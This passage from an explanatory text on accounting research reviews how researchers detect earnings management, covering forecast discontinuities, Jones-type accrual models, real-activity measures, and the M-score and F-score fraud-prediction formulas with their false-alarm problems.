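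Low uncertainty could help managers too, since a steady forecast gives them a fixed target. The researchers therefore controlled for how much the consensus had moved over the previous 360 days, but the effect of disagreement remained. They also looked at quarters in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had found that a company materially overstated its earnings. Those companies were more likely than others to report a surprise of zero or one cent, but not significantly more likely to just beat a forecast than to just miss it. Such cases are rare and often involve large sums, so they are weak evidence about managers who raise earnings by a cent within the accounting rules.

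Guidance seems to explain some of the pattern, but not all. In data from November 2000 onwards, the link between low disagreement and small beats was stronger in quarters when companies had issued public guidance, but it was still strong when they had not. This is less direct evidence of shading by analysts than the bundling study provides, because disagreement indicates how easy it would be to shade a forecast, not whether anyone did.

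### When investors expect a beat

Investors can learn that forecasts are too low and adjust their own expectations. Fortune's *Surprise! No one cares about earnings beats* (2012) reported that an average of 74% of S&P 500 companies had beaten forecasts each quarter over the previous three years. In the first quarter of 2012, shares in companies that beat the forecast had a median return of 0% over two days, down from 0.7% a quarter earlier. Shares in companies that missed fell by 2.8%, so managers still had good reason to avoid a miss.

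Heater, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Winning is not enough*, found that companies fell short of forecasts by an average of one to two cents in the 1990s but beat them by the same average amount in the 2010s. Over the same period, the average share price reaction to an earnings announcement went from a gain of 0.30% to a loss of 0.30%. The proportion of companies that met or beat the forecast stayed about the same, but fewer did so narrowly and more beat it by a wide margin. Investors also reacted more and more negatively to companies that only just met or beat the forecast.

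Heater and colleagues used analysts' past errors and the earnings surprises at similar companies to estimate what investors actually expected. In most of the past two decades, their model predicted that companies would beat forecasts by an average of one to two cents. When a company's surprise was close to the predicted one, its share price on average did not react. If the model predicts that the furniture maker will beat its 48-cent forecast by two cents, reported earnings of 49 cents beat the forecast but are one cent less than investors expected.

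The penalty for just meeting a forecast gives managers a reason to aim higher. But lower forecasts would also turn small beats into large ones without any change in earnings. The executives in Graham and colleagues' survey said they would rather meet or slightly beat a target than give the market a big surprise every quarter. If managers still prefer that, lower forecasts may explain more of the trend than managers aiming higher.

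Whichever is right, the pile-up just above the published forecast should weaken as investors stop using that forecast as their standard. It may not reappear clearly elsewhere, because investors expect a different margin from each company and nobody publishes those margins. Heater and colleagues describe the discontinuity at forecasts as disappearing. The discontinuity in the longer quarterly data doesn't contradict this, because a sample that pools many years can show a break that has faded in the most recent ones.

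### A threshold that someone has placed

Many researchers have treated companies that just meet a forecast as suspected of managing earnings. That can lead them to attribute to managers a pattern that analysts caused. Earlier studies had found, for example, that companies were less likely to just meet forecasts when past accounting choices had inflated their balance sheets, in the fourth quarter (when auditors examine the accounts), and when analysts also forecast cash flow. All three conditions seemed to make earnings harder to manage, but they also coincide with greater disagreement among analysts. The study of 118,730 quarterly results reproduced seven significant negative relationships of this kind, and five of them disappeared after the researchers controlled for disagreement.

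Some companies do reach forecasts by manipulating their accounts. Chu, Dechow and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining a Reputation for Consistently Beating Earnings Expectations and the Slippery Slope*, found that companies that had faced enforcement action from the Securities and Exchange Commission had consistently beaten analysts' forecasts. They examined whether wanting to keep up such a record can push executives from choices that accounting rules allow into manipulation. A run of small beats may therefore deserve a closer look, even though many companies with the same record just had analysts who issued forecasts that were easy to beat.

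Anyone who can guess where results will fall can create a pile-up by setting the threshold just below a cluster of them, even if nobody changed a result to reach it. A histogram measures each result's distance from the threshold, so it looks the same whether the results moved up or the threshold moved down.

Comparing a company's earnings with an earlier forecast can sometimes show researchers which of the two moved. The furniture maker's 49 cents falls short of the 50 cents that analysts forecast before the managers' hints. But if orders really had slowed in the meantime, the analysts would have been right to lower their forecast, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that they did so to help the company.

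## Estimating which accruals were a matter of choice

A histogram may show that too many companies landed just above a threshold, but not which of them adjusted their accounts to get there. Researchers use accrual models to try to identify those companies. They predict a company's normal accruals from its sales and equipment, then subtract that prediction from the accruals it reported. The remainder, called discretionary accruals, is an estimate of what its managers chose to add or take away.

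Many accruals involve no such choice. If the furniture workshop sells more tables on credit, its customers owe more in December and its accruals rise. If it buys a $10,000 saw that will last ten years, it records $1,000 of the cost as depreciation each year, which lowers earnings long after it paid for the saw. Companies with a lot of machinery therefore tend to have negative accruals in an ordinary year.

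### The Jones model

The first benchmarks were crude. Some researchers in the 1980s compared a company's accruals with their average in earlier years, and others compared them with the previous year's. Either way, a company that doubled its sales or built a factory could look as if it had manipulated its accounts. The accounting researcher Jennifer Jones published a model in 1991 that allows for both:

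total accruals = *a* + *b*₁ × change in sales + *b*₂ × plant and equipment + residual

The researcher divides every amount by the company's assets and uses linear regression to find the values of *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that fit the data best. The residual is the estimate of discretionary accruals.

Jones estimated the coefficients from each company's own earlier years, which requires many years of accounts. Most later researchers have instead fitted the model to all the companies in one industry in one year. The residuals then average zero within each industry and year, so if every furniture maker inflated its accruals by the same proportion of assets, the model's estimate of normal accruals would include the inflation.

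Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney fixed a different weakness in the Jones model in 1995. If managers invent a sale on credit, sales and accruals both rise, and the Jones model attributes part of the extra accruals to growth. The modified Jones model subtracts the change in receivables, the money customers owe, from the change in sales, so only sales that customers have paid for count as growth.

Dechow and colleagues fitted the modified model to 637 combinations of industry and year between 1988 and 2000. The average coefficient was 0.043 on the change in sales minus the change in receivables, and −0.051 on plant and equipment. Suppose a furniture company has assets of $1 million, including plant worth $500,000, and its sales rose by $200,000 and its receivables by $50,000. The table leaves out the intercept *a*, which differs between industries and years.

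| | Amount ($ thousands) | Coefficient | Expected accruals ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in sales less rise in receivables | 150 | 0.043 | +6.5 |
| Plant and equipment | 500 | −0.051 | −25.5 |
| Total | | | −19.0 |

The company reported accruals of +$20,000, so its discretionary accruals are about $39,000, or 3.9% of its assets. If this estimate is taken at face value, the managers added $39,000 to the year's earnings.

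With coefficients like these, the 1995 correction makes little difference. If the whole $50,000 increase in receivables came from invented sales, the original model would treat it as growth and raise expected accruals by about $2,000. The other $48,000 would still appear as discretionary accruals.

### What the models leave unexplained

On average, the modified model explained only 9% of the variation in accruals between companies in the same industry and year, as measured by adjusted R-squared. In a quarter of the 637 regressions, it explained none of the variation after adjusting for the number of variables. The resulting discretionary accruals had a correlation of 0.93 with total accruals, so ranking companies by either measure would give nearly the same order.

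Growth is one reason for the poor fit. The furniture company's receivables rose by a quarter of its extra sales, as they would if it had always given customers three months to pay. In that case, the entire $50,000 increase is a normal result of selling more furniture. Adding it to the −$25,500 for plant gives expected accruals of +$24,500, and discretionary accruals fall from $39,000 to −$4,500. The model flagged the company because it used an average coefficient that fits few individual companies.

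Dechow and colleagues tried to improve the fit in three steps. They first added back the normal growth in receivables, about $7 for every extra $100 of sales, but this raised the average R-squared only from 9.2% to 9.3%. They then included the previous year's accruals, about 22% of which persist into the next year, and the R-squared rose to 17%. Finally, they added the next year's sales growth, because companies build up inventory when they expect to sell more, and the R-squared reached 20%. An investor reading new accounts can't use this last version, because next year's sales aren't yet known.

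A model of this kind can fit poorly and still be sound, because if managers manipulated accruals on a large scale, their choices would end up in the residual and the R-squared would be low. But in the richest version, the residuals, which are the estimated discretionary accruals, had a standard deviation of nearly 11% of assets. The finance chiefs surveyed by Dichev and colleagues put the typical misstatement at about 10% of earnings, or 1% of assets for a company earning 10% on its assets. If they were even roughly right, most of what the models label discretionary is something else.

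The accounting researcher Ray Ball made a similar objection in 2013, as Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) recount in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*. Ball argued that academic studies implied implausibly large amounts of earnings management. He also found it odd that auditors, who have much better information and good reasons to look, apparently miss distortions that academics claim to find in published figures.

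### Growth, poor performance and false alarms

A model that was merely noisy would still give the right answer on average over enough companies. But the errors in discretionary accruals depend on how well a company is doing, and averaging does not remove them. Kothari, Leone and Wasley (2002), in *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures*, use a simplified company to show where the problem comes from. It earns a constant margin π on its sales *S*, and customers still owe a fraction α of the year's sales at the end of it. If sales have grown by ε since last year, then

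earnings = π*S*

accruals = αε

cash flow = π*S* − αε

The company's sales rise by $200,000 to $1.2 million. With a margin of 10% and a quarter of sales unpaid, it earns $120,000, of which $70,000 is cash and $50,000 is accruals. The accruals arise from the growth in sales, without any doubtful estimates by its managers.

Such accruals would average out to zero over a large sample if growth were unpredictable, but fast-growing companies often keep growing, and companies with unusually high or low profits tend to move back towards ordinary ones. A researcher who studies companies that have just done very well or very badly will therefore find unusual accruals even if nobody manipulated anything. Write-offs add to the problem among companies with large losses. Closing a factory, for example, produces a large negative accrual, which looks in the model as if managers had pushed earnings down.

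Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found in 1995 that every model they tried produced too many false positives in samples of companies with extreme performance. This is a problem because researchers usually study companies that have changed auditors, replaced a chief executive or issued shares, and such companies are often doing unusually well or badly.

Kothari and colleagues correct for profitability by comparing each company with another in the same industry that has a similar return on assets, which is profit divided by assets. They estimate discretionary accruals for both and subtract one from the other. If the furniture company's figure is 3.9% of assets and a similarly profitable competitor's is 3.0%, only the remaining 0.9% counts as suspicious. A researcher could instead add profitability to the regression, but accruals don't rise in a straight line with profits, as that method would require.

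In Kothari and colleagues' simulations, matching removed most of the false alarms in samples such as fast-growing companies or companies with low share prices relative to their book value. They also repeated an earlier study of companies selling new shares, which had found high discretionary accruals around the sale and a reversal afterwards. With matching, the accruals were smaller and there was no reliable reversal.

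Matching subtracts one noisy estimate from another, and if the two errors are independent and equally large, the result is about 40% noisier than either. It can also remove real earnings management, because a competitor in the same position may have the same reasons to manage its earnings. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, but reply that a researcher usually wants to know whether some event led companies to manage earnings more than their peers did. The problem is serious for companies that report a tiny profit, though, because a match on this year's return on assets will also have reported a tiny profit, and may also have managed its earnings to do so.

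*Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms* (Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2026) offers a more basic explanation for why discretionary accruals rise with reported profits. Suppose every company truly earns 10% on its assets. A company that reports 13% must have overstated its earnings by three points, and one that reports 8% must have understated them by two. Discretionary accruals then rise one for one with reported profits, even if all the misstatements are honest errors.

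True profitability does vary, of course, which weakens the link. Fiechter and Wallmeier show that if errors are unrelated to true profitability, discretionary accruals rise with reported earnings at a rate of

σ²(error) ÷ [σ²(true profitability) + σ²(error)]

If true profitability has a standard deviation of 10% of assets and errors have one of 5%, the rate is 25 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.2. Companies that report profits ten points above average will have overstated them by two points on average. This pattern can arise without manipulation and without any effect of growth on accruals.

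This explanation also shows when matching on current profits overcorrects. If managers add 2% of assets to earnings, the company is compared with a more profitable one, whose discretionary accruals are 0.4 points higher on average. Matching therefore reduces measured manipulation to 1.6% of assets. Keung and Shih (2014) had earlier asked in *Measuring discretionary accruals* whether matched models were better than the models they replaced.

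Fiechter and Wallmeier conclude that the right version of the modified Jones model depends on how the researcher picked the suspects. They recommend adding cash flow if the suspects are effectively a random selection, and profitability if the researcher chose them by their reported earnings. They tested the versions by adding manipulation of known size to the accounts of American companies from 1987 to 2022. All versions did about equally well for suspects chosen at random, but the wrong one could give badly biased results for suspects chosen by reported earnings. The test partly relies on the same assumptions as their theory, because they had to use the theory to estimate each company's true earnings.

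Researchers have not settled on one version of the model. Among 93 studies of earnings management that appeared in leading journals between 2016 and 2020, Breuer and Schütt (2021) counted 26 that used the modified Jones model, 26 that added cash flow and 42 that added profitability. They favour averaging over many versions, with more weight on those the data support, and found that this predicts normal accruals better than relying on one. Averaging cannot help much if all the versions have the same bias.

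### How much manipulation the tests can detect

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney checked the models by adding manipulation of known size to real accounts and counting how often a test detected it. *Earnings management*, a chapter of an online textbook on Ian Gow's website, repeats two of their experiments with American accounts from 1950 to 1991. The first experiment leaves the accounts unaltered. It picks 1,000 companies at random, and one random year for each, then tests whether discretionary accruals were unusually high in that year.

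A test at the 5% level should falsely flag about 5% of the companies. The Jones model falsely flagged 10.3% and the modified version 10.6%, while the cruder benchmarks from the 1980s flagged between 5.6% and 6.5%. Some of the excess probably arises because the replication took a shortcut and ignored the extra uncertainty in predicting a year not used to fit the model. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney had corrected for that uncertainty.

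The second experiment added a fixed amount to each company's earnings in the chosen year by understating expenses, inventing sales or recording real sales too early. When the added amount was less than 10% of assets ($100,000 for the furniture company), the tests generally detected it well under half the time. A company that needs a few thousand dollars to avoid a loss could take them from its allowance for unpaid bills, and such a test would have no realistic chance of detecting it.

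These tests looked at one company at a time. Kothari and colleagues tested samples of 100 companies and got much better results with their matched measure, as one would expect from averaging. It detected average manipulation of 2% of assets in roughly 30% to 50% of samples, and 4% in about 90%. If discretionary accruals have a standard deviation of 11% of assets, the average for 100 companies has a standard error of about 1.1%, so 2% is borderline and 4% is usually clear. But every company in those samples had manipulated its earnings by the same amount. If only one in four had done so, each of those companies would have had to add 8% of assets to its earnings to produce an average of 2%.

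The models are better at detecting fraud. Dechow and colleagues examined 48 cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused companies of overstating earnings. When they sorted all companies into ten groups by discretionary accruals, the top group contained more of these cases than any other. The more complex versions of the model detected no more of the cases than the basic one, although they explained twice as much of the variation in accruals.

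### Discretionary accruals on both sides of zero

Dechow and colleagues used these models to test the usual explanation for the discontinuity at zero. If managers turn small losses into small profits by adjusting accruals, companies with small profits should have high discretionary accruals. Companies with small losses should have discretionary accruals similar to those of other companies, because they did not make the adjustment.

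Among 47,847 company-years from 1988 to 2000, Dechow and colleagues found 1,646 with profits of up to 1% of market value and 797 with losses of up to 1%. Discretionary accruals averaged 2.2% of assets for companies with small profits, well above the average of zero for all other companies. But they averaged 1.7% for companies with small losses, and the difference of half a percentage point was not statistically significant. In the two narrower intervals next to zero, 61% of the companies with profits had positive discretionary accruals, compared with 63% of those with losses.

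The researchers then removed every company with positive discretionary accruals. If those companies had caused the pile-up just above zero, removing them should have shrunk it. Instead, the ratio of companies just above zero to those just below rose slightly, from 2.30 to 2.45.

The discontinuity may have another cause, such as taxes, write-offs, listing rules or managers who worked harder to make a profit. Or managers may have caused it by manipulating earnings, and the models are too weak to detect the manipulation. Dechow and colleagues said the evidence could not settle the matter. A reader without a prior view should regard the cause as unknown, though one already convinced that manipulation causes the discontinuity should conclude that the accrual models don't work.

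They offered several arguments that their model was strong enough. It ranked the enforcement cases highly, and the accruals it labelled discretionary were less likely than other earnings to recur the next year. Among companies with small profits, earnings fell the next year by 5.0% of market value if discretionary accruals had been positive and by 2.0% if they had not. Shares of the companies with positive discretionary accruals trailed the market by 9.1%, compared with 0.2% for the others. These results suggest that the model identifies temporary earnings. But honest mistakes and unusual events also produce temporary earnings, and companies with small losses and positive discretionary accruals had similar declines.

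Dechow and colleagues also calculated that a difference of 0.7% of assets between the two groups would have been significant. They considered a difference that large feasible because earnings in the two groups were about 1% of market value apart. But that would require most of the companies with small profits to have managed their earnings, and by the paper's own estimate, 85% to 90% of them would have reported small profits anyway. If the other 10% to 15% had each added 1% of assets, the group's average would have risen by at most 0.15% of assets.

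Even under a more generous assumption, the average would rise far too little for the test to detect. Suppose small profits and small losses would have been equally common without earnings management, at about 1,220 each. Then about 425 companies crossed zero, or 26% of those with small profits, and the average would have risen by 0.26%.

The result after removing companies with positive discretionary accruals has the same weakness. If the estimates are mostly noise, this is much like removing companies at random, which would leave the discontinuity unchanged. Dechow and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote. Their findings are therefore better evidence of the limits of accrual models than of the cause of the discontinuity, and they make the ordinary explanations neither more nor less likely.

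They do not explain why companies with small losses also had high discretionary accruals. Dechow and colleagues suggest that some had raised earnings during the year, but their auditors refused the last adjustments they needed. Bonus plans might also reward managers for every extra dollar of earnings. *Earnings Management in the Aftermath of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Disappearance* cites James Hansen, who found in 2010 that companies missing one benchmark managed accruals to reach others, such as the analysts' forecast. A company that loses one cent a share, for example, beats a forecast of a two-cent loss. If these explanations are right, companies with small losses make a poor comparison group, because many of them are managing earnings too.

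### Discounts, overproduction and spending cuts

Managers may also have crossed zero by changing how the business operates. If the furniture company cancels $20,000 of advertising, its earnings and cash flow both rise by $20,000 and its accruals do not change, so even a perfect accrual model would not reveal the cut. Overproduction is easier to detect because it adds to inventory, which is part of accruals. Suppose a factory with fixed costs of $100,000 sells 1,000 tables. If it makes 1,000, each is assigned $100 of the fixed costs. If it makes 1,250, each is assigned $80, so the cost of the tables it sold falls by $20,000, and that amount is carried into the next year as part of the cost of the unsold tables.

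Roychowdhury looked for signs of each method in the accounts. Production costs in the table are the cost of goods sold plus the increase in inventory. Delaying a write-off of old stock does not change this total, so the total mostly reflects real production.

| | Cash flow, given sales | Production costs, given sales | Discretionary spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts or easier credit | Lower | Higher | |
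| Overproduction | Lower | Higher | |
| Cuts in advertising, research or administration | Higher | | Lower |

He predicted normal production costs, cash flow and discretionary spending for each industry and year from sales and recent changes in sales, much as Jones had done for accruals. The models explained an average of 89%, 45% and 38% of the variation in these measures, respectively, a better fit than accrual models usually achieve.

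Roychowdhury studied 21,758 company-years from 1987 to 2001 and classed as suspect the 503 with a reported profit of less than 0.5% of assets. After allowing for size, growth prospects and profit, he compared these first with all the others and then only with those with a profit or loss of no more than 7.5% of assets.

| Difference for the suspects, as a share of assets | From all other companies | From companies nearer zero |
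|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | −2.0% | −1.7% |
| Discretionary spending | −5.9% | −1.8% |
| Production costs | +5.0% | +2.8% |

All six differences were statistically significant. Production costs are the best evidence, because none of the other 29 intervals near zero had significantly higher costs than the rest. Bad business conditions cannot easily explain this, since companies making losses presumably faced worse ones. The excess was also larger in manufacturing, where overproduction is possible. Discretionary spending was less distinctive, because it was also significantly low in two intervals on the loss side.

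The sizes are harder to believe. If a company with a profit of under 0.5% of assets had cut its spending by 5.9% of assets, it would otherwise have lost more than 5%. The 5.9% is an average for all 503 suspects, so if only a quarter of them were manipulating, those companies must have cut by an average of more than 23%. The comparison with companies nearer zero gives a more plausible 1.8%, but even that would mean average cuts of about 7% if only a quarter were manipulating.

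Differences in business model could account for some of this. A furniture discounter that hardly advertises has high production costs and low discretionary spending every year, and its thin margins also make a small profit likely. Roychowdhury compared companies within broad industries, so the discounter would still be compared with expensive brands. The real-activity measures also have the same problem as accruals. *Earnings Management in the Aftermath of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Disappearance* cites a 2013 study by Subprasiri Siriviriyakul that directly compared companies with small profits to companies with small losses and found no difference in real activities.

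### Looking for earnings that reverse

Gerakos and colleagues tried to avoid residuals by looking at the following year's earnings. An understated allowance for bad debts reverses through later accruals. If a company instead cuts advertising to $100 below the sensible level, it loses at least $100 of sales the next year, and that loss reduces its cash flow. Researchers can therefore check whether suspect companies' earnings fall faster than other companies', and whether the fall is in accruals or cash.

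The first companies examined were those whose annual earnings had risen slightly without sales growth. Their earnings were less persistent than other companies', and neither accrual manipulation nor real operating decisions alone could explain the pattern. The best fit attributed 65% of the earnings management to accruals and 35% to operating decisions. That split depends on the model's assumptions, including that manipulated accruals reverse completely within a year.

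They then compared companies that met their fourth-quarter forecast exactly or beat it by a cent with companies that missed it by one or two cents. Earnings were again less persistent among the companies that had reached the threshold, but this time the difference came only from accruals. That fits the timing, since managers can still change an estimate when it is too late to change the business. The result is also some evidence that analysts don't account for the whole pile-up at forecasts, because a low forecast would not make a company's later earnings fall.

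## Scores that flag likely manipulators

Accrual models flag companies that depart from the norm for their industry, whereas manipulation scores are built from companies that regulators or journalists have already exposed. A researcher compares those companies' accounts with everyone else's, picks out the ratios that differ, and fits a formula that combines them into a single number. The researcher then chooses a cut-off, and anyone using the score investigates the companies above it. A low cut-off catches more manipulators but also flags more honest companies, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

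In this literature, "manipulator" usually means a company that broke the rules. The CFA Institute, which trains investment analysts, uses the word this way when it introduces the M-score, the best-known formula.

### The eight ratios in the M-score

*The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999) presented the M-score. According to *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011), Beneish compared a few dozen manipulators with 2,332 other companies from the same industries and years. Seven of his eight variables are indices that compare a ratio in two successive years, so a value of 1 means the ratio did not change. The eighth is accruals as a share of assets.

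| Variable | Calculation | What it may reveal | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables | Unpaid customer bills ÷ sales, this year over last | Invented or premature sales | +0.920 |
| Gross margin | (Sales − cost of goods sold) ÷ sales, last year over this | A worsening business, which gives managers a motive | +0.528 |
| Asset quality | Share of assets other than current assets, plant and securities, this year over last | Costs recorded as assets | +0.404 |
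| Sales growth | Sales, this year over last | Pressure to keep up fast growth | +0.892 |
| Depreciation | Rate of depreciation, last year over this | Costs spread over more years to raise profit | +0.115 |
| Overheads | Selling and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year over last | Sales outrunning the costs of making them, if the index is low | −0.172 |
| Debt | Debt ÷ assets, this year over last | Pressure from lenders | −0.327 |
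| Accruals | (Earnings − operating cash flow) ÷ assets | Profit without cash behind it | +4.679 |

The score is the sum of the variables, each multiplied by its coefficient, minus 4.840. Growing debt lowers the score, although the debt variable was meant to raise it. With so few manipulators in the sample, the coefficient on a weak variable can easily have the wrong sign by chance.

If nothing has changed since last year and accruals are zero, the seven indices contribute 2.36 and the score is −2.48. The estimated probability of manipulation is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of that score, about 0.7%.

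*Formulas for detection* (Harrington, 2005) lists the average values of five of the variables for Beneish's manipulators. The table shows how much each average adds to −2.48 if the other three variables stay neutral.

| Variable | Manipulators' average | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Receivables | 1.465 | +0.428 |
| Gross margin | 1.193 | +0.102 |
| Asset quality | 1.254 | +0.103 |
| Sales growth | 1.607 | +0.541 |
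| Overheads | 1.041 | −0.007 |

The total is 1.17, so this company scores −1.31, which corresponds to a probability of about 9.5%. Nearly half of the increase comes from sales growth, which is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

A few extreme cases pull these averages up. Harrington also gives the medians, which are 1.281 for receivables, 1.411 for sales growth and close to 1 for the rest. A company with those values would score only −1.83.

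### Choosing a cut-off

The usual cut-off is −1.78, which Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, still uses. It corresponds to a probability of 3.75%, which may seem low for an accusation, but the cut-off is meant to keep the total cost of errors down. If *p* is the probability that a company is manipulating its accounts, investigating it makes sense when

*p* × cost of missing a manipulator > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

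At a 3.75% probability of manipulation, the expected costs of flagging a company and of not flagging it are equal if missing a manipulator costs about 26 times as much as a false alarm. An investor who could lose everything might set the cut-off lower, while someone who had to pay for each investigation might set it higher.

Many users apply a different cut-off, −2.22. Harrington ties it to a score based on five ratios, so it does not belong to the eight-variable formula, but people use it with both. For example, the data provider LSEG calculates the eight-variable score, treats companies above −1.78 as likely manipulators, and considers the accounts of those below −2.22 fairer.

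The furniture company from the discussion of accrual models scores between the two cutoffs. Its sales grew by 20%, its receivables stayed at a quarter of sales, and its accruals were 2% of assets. If nothing else changed, its score is −2.21, so anyone using the −2.22 cutoff would flag it because its sales grew.

The choice also matters for the M-score's most famous success. In 1998, students at Cornell University calculated a score of −1.89 for Enron, three years before it collapsed. Harrington counts this as a warning because it is above −2.22. But the students' score included leverage, which is not among Harrington's five ratios, and Enron would not have been flagged under the cut-off for the eight-variable score.

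### The F-score

Dechow and her co-authors wanted a score that anyone could calculate for any company, with error rates that applied to the whole market. They examined 2,190 enforcement releases issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1982 and 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated their accounts. For the basic version of the score, they compared 494 company-years of overstated earnings with 132,967 other company-years, without matching companies by industry or size.

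The first step is to calculate

*v* = −7.893 + 0.790 × accruals + 2.518 × change in receivables + 1.191 × change in inventory + 1.979 × soft assets + 0.171 × growth in cash sales − 0.932 × change in return on assets + 1.029 × new financing

Accruals here include changes in long-term operating assets. Soft assets are the share of assets that is neither cash nor property, plant and equipment, so their value depends more on managers' estimates. New financing equals 1 if the company issued shares or debt during the year and 0 otherwise.

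The estimated probability is *e*ᵛ ÷ (1 + *e*ᵛ). The F-score is this probability divided by 0.0037, the share of misstated company-years in the sample, so a score of 1 means average risk. For Enron in 2000, *v* was −4.575, the probability was 1.02% and the F-score was 2.76.

Unlike the M-score, the F-score uses the level of soft assets and whether the company raised money. A company can have a high level of soft assets and raise money without anything unusual in its accounts. A company with half its assets soft and every other variable at zero has an F-score of 0.27 if it raises no money and 0.76 if it does. About 82% of the companies in the sample raised money in a given year, so the variable mostly lowers the scores of the rest.

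Dechow and colleagues also tried adding leases, employee numbers and share returns to their score. The basic version put 51% of the misstated years in the top fifth of scores, and the fullest version put 48% there, though on a smaller sample. Ordinary accruals identified the SEC's cases better than discretionary accruals from the modified Jones model did.

The average F-score of the misstating companies was already about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement. It peaked at about 1.9 and then fell to about 1.0. One interpretation is that managers used up the flexibility within the rules before they broke them. Another is that they had overinvested, expecting growth, and resorted to manipulation when it did not come. Either way, a high score may reflect a situation that often precedes fraud, rather than the fraud itself.

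### Why most flagged companies are innocent

Suppose 1% of companies are manipulators, and a score flags 76% of them and wrongly flags 17.5% of other companies. Applied to 10,000 companies, the score gives these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Other companies | 1,733 | 8,167 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,809 | 8,191 | 10,000 |

Only 76 of the 1,809 flagged companies, or about 4%, are manipulators. A flagged company is about four times as likely to be a manipulator as a company chosen at random, which helps someone decide where to look first, but most flagged companies have not manipulated their accounts. This is because the base rate of manipulation is low. Honest companies outnumber manipulators by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

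The assumed catch rate may be too high. Beneish told Harrington that the best success rate he had achieved was 50%. At that rate, and with the same false alarm rate, fewer than 3 in 100 flagged companies would be manipulators.

Overall accuracy is misleading because manipulators are rare. The score in the example classifies 82% of companies correctly, close to the 83% that Beneish claims for the M-score, but a score that never flagged any company would classify about 99% correctly.

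The share of flags that are correct also depends on what counts as manipulation. If 18.4% of companies misrepresent their earnings, as finance chiefs told Dichev and colleagues, the same error rates would make about half of all flags correct. But there is no particular reason to expect a score fitted to serious fraud to catch 76% of companies that shift earnings by a few cents a share within the rules.

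Real figures for the F-score are worse than the example, partly because the SEC's cases made up only 0.4% of the sample.

| F-score cut-off | Misstatements caught | Others wrongly flagged | Known misstatements among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 68.6% | 36.3% | 0.7% |
| 1.85 | 32.6% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 2.45 | 18.8% | 5% | 1.4% |

These rates come from the same companies that Dechow and her co-authors used to fit the formula, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms by a factor of seven but still leaves about 70 false alarms for every misstatement found.

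At a cut-off of 1.00, the score flags 48,621 company-years, of which 339 contain misstatements, or one in every 143. Dechow and her co-authors assume that an investigation costs $1 and always finds any misstatement, so using this cut-off pays when a missed case costs more than $143. They add that an auditor should investigate every company if a missed case costs more than $250. But that advice relies on average costs, when it should use the cost of the extra investigations. The 84,840 company-years below the cut-off contain 155 misstatements, so finding those would cost about $547 each. If a missed case costs $300, an auditor would still do better not to investigate them.

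### Later successes, failures and costs

Beneish has collected scores for several companies that later collapsed or admitted fraud. The table adds the verdict at his own cut-off.

| Company | Year | M-score | Above −1.78? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satyam, India | 2007 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Satyam, India | 2008 | −1.84 | No |
| Kangmei, China | 2017 | −1.11 | Yes |
| Wirecard, Germany | 2017 | −1.16 | Yes |
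| WorldCom, United States | 2001 | −2.65 | No |
| Carillion, United Kingdom | 2016 | −2.11 | No |

The score came more than two years before Wirecard's shares fell from $113 to $15 in a week. Satyam's score for 2007 was extreme mainly because its asset quality index jumped to 7.042 after dropping to 0.039 the year before. An index can change sharply when the figure it starts from is very small. If that index had been 1, Satyam would have scored −1.74, just past the cut-off.

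WorldCom recorded some of its running costs as investment in its network. This raised both earnings and operating cash flow, so accruals hardly changed. The asset quality index also leaves out plant and equipment. The M-score is therefore poorly suited to detecting this method, even when the amounts are enormous.

A few well-known cases are weak evidence of how often the score succeeds. *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013) tested it more broadly, on data that Beneish had not used to build it. Shares in companies with high M-scores earned lower returns, among both small and large companies and at every level of accruals. The score evidently contained information that investors had missed. But lower returns don't prove manipulation, because companies with fast growth and shrinking margins can disappoint investors without manipulating their earnings.

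Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven models in money. Even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they caught, and all seven cost auditors more than they saved. Beneish illustrates this with a model that catches 70% of frauds and wrongly flags 40% of the rest:

| | Number | Average per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 217 | $156 million saved | $33.9 billion |
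| False alarms | 54,400 | $1.2 million spent | $65.3 billion |

With these averages, an auditor breaks even at 130 false alarms per fraud, but this model produces about 250. A few enormous cases also dominate the savings. The median saving is $6.5 million and the median false alarm costs $0.3 million, so the break-even point in more typical cases would be about 22.

The risk of lawsuits over false positives is another reason for auditors to avoid the M-score. Beneish told the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches, that this risk worried audit firms' lawyers. He could not raise the score's success rate without producing more false positives.

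Regulators can use several of the models because they decide how many cases to open. Only the M-score and a strict version of the F-score were worth using for investors, who can avoid a flagged company's shares without proving manipulation. Beneish had a stake in the comparison because the M-score is his own, but the main conclusion about auditors is unfavorable to the M-score too.

### Machine learning and a disputed result

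Machine-learning models can find combinations of figures that a simple formula misses. In 2020, Yang Bao and four co-authors published a model that used 28 raw items from company accounts instead of ratios. It combined many decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. The model flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores each year from 2003 to 2008 and found 16 company-years of fraud, compared with nine for a model based on the F-score's approach.

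Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, traced much of this advantage to how the data identified each fraud. Many frauds last several years. A model trained on a company's fraudulent accounts for 2001 and tested on its accounts for 2004 may recognize the company without having learned anything general about fraud. Bao and his co-authors knew this and meant to relabel the earlier years of any such case as honest during training.

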